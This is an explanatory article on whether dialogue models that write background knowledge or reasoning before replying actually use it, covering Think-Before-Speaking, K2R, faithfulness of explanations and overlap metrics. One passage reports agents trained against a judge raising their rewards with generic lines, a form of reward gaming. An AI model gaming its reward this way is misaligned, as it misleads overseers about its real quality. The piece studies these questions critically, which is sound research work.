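# Do dialogue models use the knowledge they generate before replying?

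## Dialogue models that write down knowledge before they reply

A dialogue model is a language model that takes the turns of a conversation so far as input and produces the next one. Most dialogue models write the reply directly, but some first write a piece of background knowledge and then write the reply with that text as part of their input. *Think Before You Speak* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a speaker says that he needs to buy some flowers for his wife. The model writes "rose is a type of flower" and then suggests that he might like red roses.

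Much of the appeal is that the generated knowledge looks like the reason for the reply. Neural networks normally produce outputs without an explanation, but this one seems to produce an explanation before it replies. In the same study, people judged that the reply used the generated knowledge about 77% of the time. But a model that wrote down nothing might well also mention roses to a man asking about flowers, so it takes care to define "use" and to say what would show it.

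### One step or two

The ordinary model has a short formula, P(R | H). H is the *dialogue history*, the turns of the conversation so far, which the model receives as input. R is the reply. P(R | H) is the probability that the model gives to R when the history is H. Language models produce text piece by piece, so this probability is a product:

P(R | H) = P(y₁ | H) × P(y₂ | H, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | H, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

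Here y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the reply (words or fragments of words). Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the history and the tokens already written. Training on human conversations adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the replies people gave more probable.

The two-step model adds *intermediate knowledge*, I, which is text stating background facts or inferences. The model first generates I from the history H, with probability P(I | H). It then generates the reply R from both H and I, with probability P(R | H, I). In the example, H is the remark about the wife, I is the sentence about roses, and R is the suggestion.

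An overall probability for the reply still exists. It is the sum over every piece of knowledge the model might have written:

P(R | H) = Σ P(I | H) × P(R | H, I)

The probability of the reply is the sum, over every possible I, of the chance that the model writes that I times the chance of the reply after it. Tuan, Wei and Wang (2020) had already built a two-stage dialogue model on this decomposition in *Knowledge Injection into Dialogue Generation via Language Models*, a year before the roses example.

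The second step also includes H, so the model still has the whole conversation as input when it writes the reply. It could write a good sentence about roses, not use it, and suggest roses anyway because the man asked about flowers. P(R | H, I) would then be the same for every I, and the formulas above would still hold. The knowledge and the reply would match because the history shaped both, as a *common cause*, even if neither affected the other. Writing the knowledge first allows it to influence the reply but doesn't guarantee that it will.

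"Using" the knowledge can mean several things. *Presence* means that words or the answer from the knowledge occur in the reply, as "rose" does here, which a computer can check. *Judged use* means that someone who reads the history, the knowledge and the reply says that the reply makes use of the knowledge. *Support* means that the reply follows from the knowledge and the history, or that a reader can verify it against them. A reply that calls roses flowers has support, but one that calls them his wife's favourite flower does not, although the word is present in both. *Appropriate use* also requires some judgement, since the reply should use knowledge that is true, relevant and worth bringing in, and leave out the rest. If the man had mentioned that his wife can't stand roses, a sensible reply would not bring them up.

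A reply *depends* on the generated knowledge if different knowledge would have changed the reply or made it less probable. A single conversation can't show this, so researchers usually test it with an *intervention*. They replace, edit or remove the intermediate text, for instance by swapping the statement about roses for "tulip is a type of flower", and observe how the output changes.

### Think-Before-Speaking, step by step

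Zhou and colleagues call their method Think-Before-Speaking (TBS). Its main difficulty is getting training data. To learn P(I | H), a model needs conversations with the background facts written in, but ordinary conversations leave those facts out because both speakers already know them. Paying people to add them would have cost too much at scale, so the researchers automatically matched conversations against ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. ConceptNet stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (rose, TypeOf, flower).

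They tried two ways of matching. One of them, hard matching, works on words. A program extracts the nouns, verbs and adjectives from one turn of a conversation, reduces them to their dictionary forms and collects every ConceptNet triple that contains one of them. It then extracts the same kinds of words from the next turn and keeps a triple only if its other concept occurs there. For example, the program collects all the triples about flowers because the man's remark contains "flowers", then keeps the one that links flowers to roses because the reply contains "roses".

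Soft matching finds triples that fit the meaning of the dialogue even when the words differ. It starts with the same candidate triples and joins the turn and the next turn into one query. It then encodes the query and each triple with SentenceBERT, a network that gives sentences of similar meaning similar lists of numbers. It keeps the three triples most similar to the query, as long as their similarity scores are above 0.4.

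The conversations came from four English collections and included about 31,000 dialogues with 159,000 utterances. Hard matching found knowledge for 57,000 training instances, with an average of 1.4 facts each, while soft matching found it for 71,000, with an average of 2.8.

A bare triple is awkward input for a model trained on sentences, so the next step was to rewrite the triples with templates. One template gives a plain statement, "rose is a type of flower". The other gives a question and its answer, "What is a type of flower? Rose is a type of flower." Adding the question helped a little, although it looks redundant. When annotators compared replies from the two versions, they preferred the question-and-answer version 52.4% of the time on average, with 4.8% ties.

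The model also has to mark where the knowledge ends and the speech begins. The researchers compared putting a pair of special symbols around the knowledge with using ordinary English instructions. They used one instruction to introduce the knowledge as helpful background and another to ask what the speaker will probably say based on it. They chose hard matching, special symbols and the question-and-answer format. Combining the other options brought no significant improvement.

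For the training itself they took DialoGPT-medium, a Microsoft model already trained for conversation, and split each example in two. In one half the input is the history and the target is the knowledge. In the other half the input is the history plus the knowledge, and the target is the reply. (The history can also carry the knowledge from earlier turns, in the order turn, knowledge, turn, knowledge. Zhou and colleagues write H′ for this fuller version.) The training minimises two quantities:

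−log P(I | H′) for the knowledge, and −log P(R | H′, I) for the reply

Each half of the loss is small when the model gives the target text a high probability. Both halves adjust the same parameters, so a single model produces the knowledge and the reply. When it runs, it receives only the conversation and has to produce both itself.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the single model with two separate models, one to generate the knowledge and one to reply. Annotators found the knowledge relevant about 90% of the time with separate models, against about 86% with the single model. Yet the separate models gave worse replies, both on most automatic measures and according to human judges. The researchers suggest that learning the two tasks together helps the reply. The result is a first hint that better knowledge does not always lead to better replies.

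Annotators found TBS's replies more informative, more specific and more in line with common sense than those of DialoGPT trained on the same conversations without any knowledge. They rated the two about equal in grammar, coherence and engagingness. The extra step is therefore useful, but this comparison doesn't show how it helps. The model might use the knowledge it generates when it replies, or training on the knowledge might have made it better at conversation in general.

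### Knowledge to Response and other early designs

Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, proposed nearly the same two steps for a different reason. They wanted to reduce hallucination, in which language models fluently state false things. Even models that look up documents do this, perhaps because they have to find the relevant fact and phrase it as conversation at the same time. Their method, Knowledge to Response (K2R), separates the two jobs. A knowledge model generates a piece of knowledge from the dialogue history, and a response model writes the reply from both.

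The knowledge model and the response model can share their parameters, as in TBS, with special tokens in the input marking which task to perform. They can also be separate networks that are trained separately, which makes K2R more flexible than TBS. Adolphs and colleagues used a question-answering system as the knowledge model and connected it to a response model trained on conversations, with no further training. Asked when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game, the question-answering system gives "2014" and the response model turns this into a full sentence.

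For supervised training, K2R relies on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one partner could look things up in Wikipedia and indicated which sentence each reply drew on. The response model trains only on these correct "gold" sentences, so it becomes very confident about putting whatever knowledge it receives into the reply, even at run time, when the knowledge model may be wrong.

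Adolphs and colleagues train a dialogue model so that developers can adjust how much its replies rely on the knowledge it is given. For each training example, they draw a random number p between 0 and 1 and, with probability 1 − p, replace the correct knowledge with a random wrong piece. They also give the model a confidence score, which is 10 × p rounded to a whole number. The knowledge is almost always right in training examples with a score of 10 and almost always wrong in those with a score of 0, so the model can learn how far to rely on it at each score. A developer then chooses the score at run time. How much such models use their knowledge therefore depends a good deal on their training.

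In *Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation*, Liu, Patwary and colleagues (2022) used a few worked examples to prompt one pretrained language model, without dialogue training, to write first the knowledge and then the reply. They used models of up to 530 billion parameters. For the reply step, they chose examples with a word-overlap ratio between knowledge and reply of 0.6 to 0.9, because they wanted replies that relied heavily on the knowledge but expected replies with too much of it to be less engaging.

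Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, added an internet search before the model writes down knowledge. Their system, SeeKeR, runs the same network three times, first to write a search query, then to copy out the relevant part of the retrieved documents, and finally to reply.

### Training knowledge built backwards from the reply

In Wizard of Wikipedia, the people who wrote the replies also marked the knowledge they used, which is about the best data of this kind available. Most conversations have no such record, so researchers have to infer the knowledge from the reply.

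Hard matching uses the next turn to choose knowledge. It attaches "rose is a type of flower" to the man's request because the next speaker said "roses". If the next speaker had said "tulips", it would have looked for a triple linking flowers to tulips. Soft matching also uses the next turn, which is half of its query.

Hard matching can give rough results, as a less tidy conversation shows. Someone says they cried on the way home from their last day at work. They are going back to school full time, and after more than ten years in the job they will miss everyone. The human partner replies that this is a long time and hopes they can stay in touch with their coworkers. Hard matching gives three facts for this exchange: "year is related to long", "long is related to miss" and "long is related to full". All three contain the word "long", which comes from the partner's reply. The partner is unlikely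 to have had any of these facts in mind.

Zhou and colleagues matched this conversation for a comparison model that receives facts taken from the real human reply even when it runs. They call such facts "response-leaking knowledge labels" and rightly note that TBS has no access to them when it runs. But the same matching procedure produced the labels that TBS learned from.

For conversations without gold knowledge, Adolphs and colleagues train K2R's knowledge model to produce noun phrases picked at random from the human reply. In a fantasy game they use for testing, a chameleon asks a farmer how he is. The knowledge step produces "the view", and the farmer replies that he is doing well and that the view is beautiful. "The view" is more a preview of the reply than knowledge in any ordinary sense. Shuster and colleagues use a similar procedure for three of their chat datasets, where the knowledge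 target is an entity from the original reply that also appears in the conversation.

The reply can also influence what knowledge a model learns to generate without supplying the words. Tuan and colleagues train their model without knowledge labels for individual conversations. The model samples a piece of knowledge from the conversation history alone, and training rewards it according to how probable that knowledge makes the human reply. A second training term keeps the generated text close to what a model trained on knowledge sentences would write, so that it doesn't become a code only the model can interpret.

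In hard-matched training examples, the reply always contains a concept from the knowledge. The knowledge step therefore learns to predict a word of the reply, and the reply step learns to include that word. A high rate of presence after training is more or less to be expected from this training.

Training on knowledge extracted from the reply still encourages a model to use that knowledge when it replies. The knowledge contains information about the reply that the dialogue history lacks, so a model that ignores it will do worse in training than one that uses it. But the knowledge doesn't record how anyone arrived at the reply, because the human speaker replied first and a program produced the facts afterwards.

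Builders of dialogue systems often still start from the finished reply, though this might look like a workaround from 2021, when suitable data were scarce. Current reasoning models write a *thinking draft*, the reasoning text that comes before the visible answer, and developers can now have a strong model write thousands of these drafts.

*VoxMind* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoken assistant that reasons before it talks or calls a tool. To make its training data, the researchers gave a language model the user's question and the final answer, and sampled a chain of reasoning to connect the two. They openly call this "reverse conditional generation". A language model, also given the answer, then scored each chain from 0 to 10. Chains below 7 got up to three attempts before the researchers discarded them. The prompt for writing the chains supplies the correct response but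 tells the model not to "back-solve from the final answer".

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DemMA*, do much the same for a system that simulates dementia patients so that carers can practise. For each turn, a model writes an explanation of the patient's state, memory and intentions. Its inputs are the patient's profile, the accessible memories, the conversation, and the utterance and gestures it is supposed to explain. The pipeline had a planning step before it generated the utterance, but oddly, the formula for the explanation leaves that plan out. The final model then learns to write the explanation before the utterance.

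Other papers follow the same practice. The prompt template in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) includes the ideal response of the character whose thoughts the model has to write. In *Recon* (2026), which models individual users, the model is given the true response and instructed to write a thought process that "must read as if the response has not been written yet". *TraceForge* (2026) describes a generator that writes the reasoning in a conversation from everything else in it, including the answer. A second model, the critic, classifies reasoning as real or generated, and the generator is trained against those classifications. A reader would presumably find it hard to tell whether the resulting reasoning was written before or after the answer.

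Other teams generate the reasoning without showing the model the target reply. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only the history and the user's latest input, then keep its reasoning and discard its reply. Because that reasoning may not lead to the reply in their data, they have the model compare the two five times and drop mismatches by majority vote. The target reply therefore still determines which reasoning they keep. Their system also makes short spoken remarks while it is reasoning, and later in the pipeline the researchers lightly rewrite the final reply to fit those remarks.

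*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest counterexample. The teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first lists the smallest set of earlier turns needed to answer the question, then reasons from them and writes the answer. Even so, a filter compares the words of each answer with the recalled turns and removes the example from the training data if the two don't match.

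Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, return to the approach of Tuan and colleagues with a newer model. The model samples thoughts from the dialogue history alone. Training makes the true human reply more probable given each thought, and makes thoughts of that kind more frequent if the reply was more probable than usual. On DailyDialog, one of the collections behind TBS, the trained model gave human replies an average log-probability of −1.24, compared with −1.72 for the same model trained directly on the replies without thoughts (closer to zero is better). The thoughts help predict what people say, but they need not match what the speaker was thinking, because training rewards any text that improves the prediction.

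### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers on these systems often use the word "faithful", which has two quite different meanings. In the first, a reply is faithful to a source text if it conveys the source's content and adds nothing false. People who worry about hallucination have this meaning in mind, and it belongs with support. Checking it requires the source and the reply, but no access to the model.

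In the second sense, an *explanation* is faithful to a model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In dialogue, a *faithful explanation* is a text that accurately represents how the model reached its output. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A separate program trained to imitate human explanations can produce very plausible ones, with no guarantee that they match anything the model did. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and believes it gives the model's actual basis for the prediction.

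The two kinds of faithfulness are also independent. A model may accurately repeat its knowledge in a reply it would have given anyway, in which case the knowledge supports the reply but does little to explain why the model gave it. Or a model may garble its knowledge, as when it generates "rose is a type of flower" and then calls roses a type of tree. That reply is unsupported, but it may still depend completely on the knowledge.

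*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. It calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has "explanatory" faithfulness if it reflects how the model decides. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the output to depend causally on the reasoning text, so the model must at least write that text first, as TBS and K2R both do.

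Zhou and colleagues use "faithful" in both senses. One of their research questions is whether TBS models "faithfully leverage the generated knowledge", which concerns how the reply uses a text. But they also list explanation among the method's main benefits. They argue that it was hard to examine how replies used knowledge in earlier models that kept it in a hidden numerical form, whereas TBS writes the knowledge out. In their introduction, they say the written knowledge provides "a faithful explanation of the response intent". In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that it provides faithful explanations of the model's "inner-workings". Under the stronger claim, "rose is a type of flower" fits the suggestion of red roses and also accurately represents how the model came to make it.

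## How often people judge the knowledge to be used in the reply

The knowledge that TBS writes can explain its replies only if the replies use it. Zhou and colleagues reported that people judged the knowledge to be used in about 77% of replies, under the heading "Most responses are knowledge grounded".

### What the annotators saw

Zhou and colleagues drew 300 instances at random from about 3,000 test dialogues for their human evaluations. They had filtered the training dialogues so that each contained at least one ConceptNet fact, but they left the test dialogues unfiltered to avoid favouring conversations in which common sense is crucial. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each instance, and the majority answer counted. The workers had to be in Canada, the UK or the US and to have at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above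 95%.

The workers answered three questions about the knowledge on the form: whether a statement made sense by itself, whether it was relevant to the dialogue, and whether the reply used it. In the instructions' example for the last question, someone announces "I just got a raise!" and the statement is "raise has consequence of happy". According to the instructions, the reply "I'm so happy for you" uses the statement, but "That's great, you will be richer!" does not.

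In this slightly odd example, the reply that counts as using the knowledge contains the word "happy" and the other doesn't, although "That's great" expresses much the same pleasure. The happy person in the first reply is also the friend, while the statement is presumably about the person who got the raise. An annotator could reasonably conclude that the task is to look for the statement's words. "I'm so happy for you" is also a very ordinary response to news of a raise. A model would often produce it without first writing anything about raises and happiness, so the instructions illustrate use with a reply that the knowledge may not have affected.

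The instructions also describe the reply as "not necessarily an appropriate" one. This is sensible, since a bad reply can still use the knowledge. For example, when a hunter says that he saw something moving and grabbed his gun, TBS generates the knowledge "move is related to change" and replies, "Did you change your mind?"

### How precise the two figures are

By the same kind of judgment, the comparison model that received facts matched to the real human reply used about 55% of them, compared with 77% for TBS. Zhou and colleagues were surprised that TBS's replies were more specific and more in line with common sense than the comparison model's, even though that model's facts came from the true reply. They suggest that the gap in knowledge use may explain this result, but add that it needs further analysis.

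The low figure is less surprising given the facts the comparison model received. They fit what the human partner said, but the model writes its own reply. In the conversation about the last day at work, it received three facts about the word "long" and replied "I know the feeling. I'm going back to school too." It is hard to see how any model could have used those facts. TBS writes its own knowledge, and the same network then replies to the same history, which might be enough to make the knowledge and the reply match more often.

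How much could the figures be off by chance? If each rests on n independent judgments, the standard error of a proportion p is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. With p = 0.77 and n = 300 the standard error is 0.024, so the interval is 77% ± 4.8 points, or roughly 72% to 82%. With p = 0.55 it is 55% ± 5.6 points, or roughly 49% to 61%. The gap of 22 points has a margin of about 7 points if we treat the two samples as separate. The luck of which dialogues they drew is therefore unlikely to account for it.

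These intervals are based on an assumed 300 judgments, a number Zhou and colleagues don't confirm for this question. They say that replies used 77% "of generated knowledge", and TBS sometimes writes two or three statements before one reply. The instructions refer to a single statement. If the workers judged the statements one at a time, several judgments would concern the same reply, and the true margin of error would be wider than one calculated from the number of judgments.

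The TBS paper also doesn't report how well annotators agreed on the use question, although it does for other questions. It measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.73 to 0.80 for the questions about sense and relevance, and 0.62 to 0.69 when annotators compared TBS's replies with DialoGPT's.

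The missing figure matters because a majority vote can turn undecided annotators into a firm-looking percentage. Suppose that each annotator said yes 69% of the time at random, without regard to the reply. The chance that at least two of three say yes would be

0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 0.77

So three people with no real agreement could also have produced the published number. That is an extreme case, and it would be unfair to assume it of annotators who agreed well on the neighbouring questions. But deciding whether a reply "makes use" of a statement is harder than deciding whether the statement makes sense, so good agreement on the other questions doesn't guarantee good agreement on this one.

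Deciding whether a reply "makes use" of a statement is harder than deciding whether the statement makes sense, so we can't assume that people agree on this question as much as they do on the others.

A later study on the same marketplace gives another reason to want the figure. Finch and Choi (2024), in *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, required workers to have 10,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, which was stricter than TBS. Their pilot workers still often gave invalid or nonsensical explanations for their choices. They added a screening task, kept just over thirty people who gave proper explanations, and then got moderate agreement on which of two replies was better. This doesn't show that the TBS workers were careless, since people who click at random don't reach a kappa of 0.73. But Finch and Choi noticed their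 problem only because workers had to explain their choices.

### Replies that use the knowledge and replies that don't

Zhou and colleagues print several randomly sampled replies, which help show what a yes might mean. In the conversation about the last day at work, TBS generates "school is related to college", followed by a reply that expresses sympathy at the news and wishes the speaker "a good college experience". Most annotators would presumably say this reply uses the knowledge. The speaker mentioned school but never college, so the word didn't come directly from the conversation history.

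The same table includes replies from four other models that had different knowledge or none, and none of those replies mentions college. DialoGPT, trained on the conversations alone, replies "That's a long time. I bet you'll miss your friends." This is some evidence that the statement made a difference, but there is only one reply per model, and the models had different training. A model could also guess college without writing it down first, because someone who goes back to school full time after ten years in a job is quite likely to be going to college.

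The clearest example of unused knowledge comes from a conversation about an unfaithful wife. A man says he was angry and hurt when he discovered the affair, and the other speaker admits that she did the same to her husband when she was young. TBS generates "man is related to young", "young is a man" and "man is related to woman". It then replies, as the man, that he was so angry and hurt he thought he was going to be physically ill. Zhou and colleagues list this as an error because the reply doesn't use the knowledge. But it is a good conversational reply, and it takes "angry and hurt" from the man's earlier turn. The second step can evidently produce a sensible reply without using poor knowledge from the first.

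Other cases are harder to classify. When a performer thanks the audience for a very special performance, TBS writes "happy is related to special" and then replies "Awww, you're so happy. It's always nice to see a happy couple." The reply uses one of the two concepts twice but doesn't express the connection between them. An annotator looking for shared words would count the knowledge as used, but one looking for the fact probably would not. Paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because a reply can convey a fact without using any of its words, and an annotator guided by the "happy" example might miss it.

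It is also unclear what using some of these statements would mean. In another conversation, someone is moving out of state for a new job, and TBS generates "job is related to work". Almost any reply about the job is consistent with that. The statement leaves out how the two are related, so it contains very little that a reply could use or get wrong. Seven of the eight different statements by TBS in the printed examples have the form "X is related to Y". Zhou and colleagues list ConceptNet's many lexical and taxonomic facts among the method's limitations.

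In *ConceptNet infused DialoGPT for Underlying Commonsense Understanding and Reasoning*, Liu, Maier and colleagues (2022) also trained DialoGPT to write ConceptNet facts along with its reply, and they too found that it produced too many "related to" facts. Their annotators compared the facts from two versions of the model and, separately, the replies. In 100 dialogues, they preferred the final version's facts 23 times and the other version's 20 times, but they preferred the final version's replies only 21 times and the other version's 28 times. These differences are small enough to be chance. Nobody asked whether the replies used the facts, so even larger differences couldn't show whether the replies had left out the better facts or had used them without improving.

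The new-job conversation appears in two of the TBS tables with the same history and the same knowledge, "job is related to work" and "pay is related to job". In one table the reply is "Oh wow! Will they pay you a lot?" In the other it is "Oh wow! How long will you be working there?" The first reply uses the statement about pay, and the second does not, though it contains a form of "work".

Both replies come from the same version of TBS, and they probably differ because the model picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. A setting called temperature first makes the likelier tokens somewhat more likely, and the model then draws from the smallest group of top tokens that covers 90% of the probability. Two runs can therefore produce one reply that uses a particular statement and another that doesn't.

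Each judgment therefore applies to only one sampled reply. An overall rate of 77% could mean that TBS uses its knowledge in every reply to 77% of conversations and never in the rest, or that each reply to any conversation has a 77% chance of using it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to sample several replies to each conversation and have people judge them all.

### The missing comparison

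The larger gap in the TBS check is that nobody judged replies written without the knowledge. Annotators could have answered the same question about DialoGPT's replies paired with TBS's statements. If they had said yes 60% of the time, most of the 77% would reflect what any model tends to say in such conversations, while a rate of 10% would make the 77% much stronger evidence that TBS uses its knowledge. We don't know which rate is closer to the truth, but 60% doesn't seem far-fetched with statements like "job is related to work".

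Finch and Choi compared replies with and without generated inferences, but they asked annotators which reply was better. Annotators preferred the replies of their main system, which selects one inference and writes from it, over those of plain GPT-3.5 in 84.3% of comparisons of overall quality. The main system's prompts also contained worked examples of good replies, which the plain prompt lacked, so the preference can't be attributed to the inferences alone. Annotators could also prefer a reply that didn't use its inference.

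A recent study of role-play has the kind of baseline that the TBS check lacks. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models playing a character repeat things the character could not have heard or understood. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. A program counts how often replies name their own scene's fact and subtracts how often they name the twin's:

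net use = share naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. Very little of this was guessing. If models guessed "warehouse" only because things are often in warehouses, they would guess it equally often in both versions and the guesses would cancel. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies contained the fact.

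Human readers also had an easier task here than the TBS workers did. They saw a reply and two candidate facts in random order, without knowing which one the model had received. Their labels matched the program's for 773 of 782 replies, with a kappa of 0.95 in one sample and 0.98 in the other. A fact such as a mirror being in a warehouse is specific and hard to mention by accident, so readers had little to disagree about. The TBS workers saw a single statement, often a vague one, so anyone inclined to say yes had no alternative to compare it with.

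Zhang also found that the rate of use varies with the conversation. It was about 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had heard it. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech from 0 to 62 points. A figure like 77% therefore partly reflects the test conversations and the input format.

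The method doesn't transfer directly to TBS because the experimenter supplies the facts in the scenes and can swap them freely, whereas TBS generates its own knowledge to suit the dialogue history. Net use is also an average. It removes guessing from the total but, as Zhang points out, doesn't show which individual replies used the fact.

### Model judges and narrower questions

Most recent work uses a language model as the judge, often checked against a sample of human ratings. The questions have also become narrower, which may matter more than the change of judge.

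*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long-running real conversations, uses a judge to mark whether a reply asserts a specific detail about the past, correct or not, that the user's latest message did not supply. Repeating what the user just said or sharing a topic with the past would not count. The judge doesn't see the model's reasoning, which therefore can't influence the verdict. On 500 replies, the judge agreed with human readers 90.6% of the time (kappa 0.80). This shows that people and models can agree about use when the question is precise, but it doesn't give a rate for generated knowledge, because the details come from earlier conversations.

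*Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the TBS arrangement. In its voice assistant, a large model generates short pieces of knowledge, and a small model, fast enough for live speech, turns them into conversation. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how much of the knowledge it reflected (coverage), and separately for whether it distorted the knowledge or added to it. Average coverage was at least 4.84 on two sets of factual questions. On the harder set, the second rating was somewhat lower, between 4.41 and 4.88 depending on the small model, a difference that a single rating of knowledge use would not have shown.

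Coverage is this high partly because every piece of knowledge in training came with a sentence that expressed it. But Srinivas and colleagues also tested the small models alone, before that training and without the knowledge, and the full system was as much as 63 points more accurate on the harder questions. The small models mostly couldn't answer these questions alone, so a correct reply is good evidence that the knowledge contributed. A reply that matches one of TBS's statements is much weaker evidence, because a language model has already learned what those statements contain.

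Some judges still combine several questions in one score. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a prompt instructs the judge to score whether a reply "correctly uses and reflects" the fact behind it, and to lower the score if the reply ignores the fact, contradicts it or adds unsupported claims. A low score could therefore mean either that the model never used the fact or that it used the fact incorrectly.

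*MOCC-R1* (2026) includes the nearest equivalent of the TBS question for generated reasoning. It describes a counselling model that writes an assessment of the client's state and an intention before it responds. A judge grades whether this plan is coherent and fits the evidence, and separately whether the response carries it out. The training reward depends on the lower of the two grades, so a good plan that the response ignores earns little.

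*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for fictional characters. The model reasons about the situation, the character's emotions and what the character would do, and a judge scores this reasoning partly on its consistency with the answer. Both systems therefore train the model to be judged as using its knowledge. A high rating afterwards partly measures how well the training worked, much as frequent word matches were to be expected from hard-matched data.

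Training against a judge can also raise the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Xu and colleagues repeatedly saw rewards rise while their agents kept producing stock gestures and lines that could have fitted many characters. They describe this as a failure of fidelity to the character, but a judge that scores whether replies are consistent with the reasoning might also reward generic replies. If the reasoning is only that the character should offer comfort, almost any sympathetic remark will seem to follow from it.

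## Measuring use by word overlap, support and probability

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and the TBS study shows how hard it is to define "use" precisely for annotators. A program can apply the same rule to every reply in a test set. Some programs count the words that the reply shares with the knowledge. Others check whether the reply follows from the knowledge, or compare the reply's probability with and without the knowledge. These methods can give very different results for the same reply.

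### Token F1

Most word-overlap scores for dialogue are versions of token F1, which comes from research on question answering. *SQuAD* (2016), a large test of reading comprehension, used it to compare a system's answer with a human one. The calculation treats each text as a bag of tokens, so word order makes no difference. *BOS Summary* (2026) spells out the same formula for a conversational test ten years later. For a reply and a piece of knowledge, it is:

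precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the reply

recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the knowledge

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Before counting, the program changes everything to lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

In one of K2R's conversations, about a husky puppy, the knowledge model generates "Huskies are used in sled dog racing", and the response model replies, "Yes, they are used for sled racing." Each text has seven tokens, and they share four: "are", "used", "sled" and "racing". Precision and recall are both 4/7, so F1 is also 4/7, or about 0.57. Half of the shared tokens are "are" and "used", which could appear in a reply about almost anything.

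Ignoring word order can also hide serious mistakes. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the knowledge is "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine." The dialogue model's reply begins "in that time" and continues "italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine". The reply has ten tokens, the knowledge has eleven, and they share nine, so F1 is 18/21, or 0.86, even though the reply gets the fact backwards.

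### Two versions of knowledge overlap in K2R

In Wizard of Wikipedia, the human partner marked the sentence behind each reply. Knowledge F1, which Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, measures the word overlap between K2R's reply and that sentence. Adolphs and colleagues add Predicted Knowledge F1, which measures the reply's overlap with the sentence that K2R generated.

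The husky reply has a Predicted Knowledge F1 of 0.57 but a Knowledge F1 of only 0.15. The sentence that the human marked was about sled dogs hauling supplies in arctic areas, and it has 19 tokens without the articles. K2R's reply shares only "for" and "sled" with it, which gives a Knowledge F1 of 4/26. Huskies do race sleds, and the reply scored low only because K2R brought up a different fact from the one the human chose.

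The test-set averages show the same pattern. K2R's Predicted Knowledge F1 was 76.4 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while its Knowledge F1 was 29.2. Its replies stayed close to the knowledge it generated, even though that knowledge often differed from the reference. When Adolphs and colleagues gave the response model the reference sentence instead, both scores were 68.6, because the knowledge it was given and the reference were then the same. Oddly, the replies overlapped less with the reference knowledge than with K2R's own, perhaps because the generated sentences were shorter or easier to fit into a conversation.

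K2R's 76.4 and the 77% from the TBS study measure different things. The TBS figure is the percentage of yes answers people gave. K2R's is an average amount of overlap, which could come from moderate copying in every reply or from complete copying in most replies and none in the rest.

The shared topic alone would also produce some overlap. A model with no knowledge step reached a Knowledge F1 of 17.4, so K2R's 29.2 is about 12 points better than the conversation history alone could provide. Predicted Knowledge F1 has no equivalent baseline, although comparing the plain model's replies with K2R's knowledge would easily provide one. The closest available comparison is a version of K2R whose confidence setting allowed it to ignore the knowledge, which still scored 37.9. Shared topics and common words could therefore account for perhaps half of the 76.4, but the rest is harder to explain that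 way.

The K2R score of 76.4 came from two separate networks, while a version with shared parameters scored 67.8. These results don't support the explanation that the match is so close because a single network writes both texts and tends to repeat itself. However, the shared version could also draw on Wikipedia while writing its reply, which may have given it other material to use.

### Whether the answer appears in the reply

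Token F1 works badly when the knowledge is very short. When asked about the Dallas Cowboys' last playoff win, K2R generates "2014" and puts it in a sentence of ten tokens, not counting articles. The reply contains all of the knowledge, so recall is 1, but precision is 0.1 and F1 is only 0.18.

For questions like this, Adolphs and colleagues check whether the answer occurs in the reply. They report how often the reply contains the correct answer and, separately, how often it contains the answer K2R generated. The second figure measures *presence* in the sense defined earlier. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show whether the reply asserts the answer or rejects it, so "It certainly wasn't 2014" would also count.

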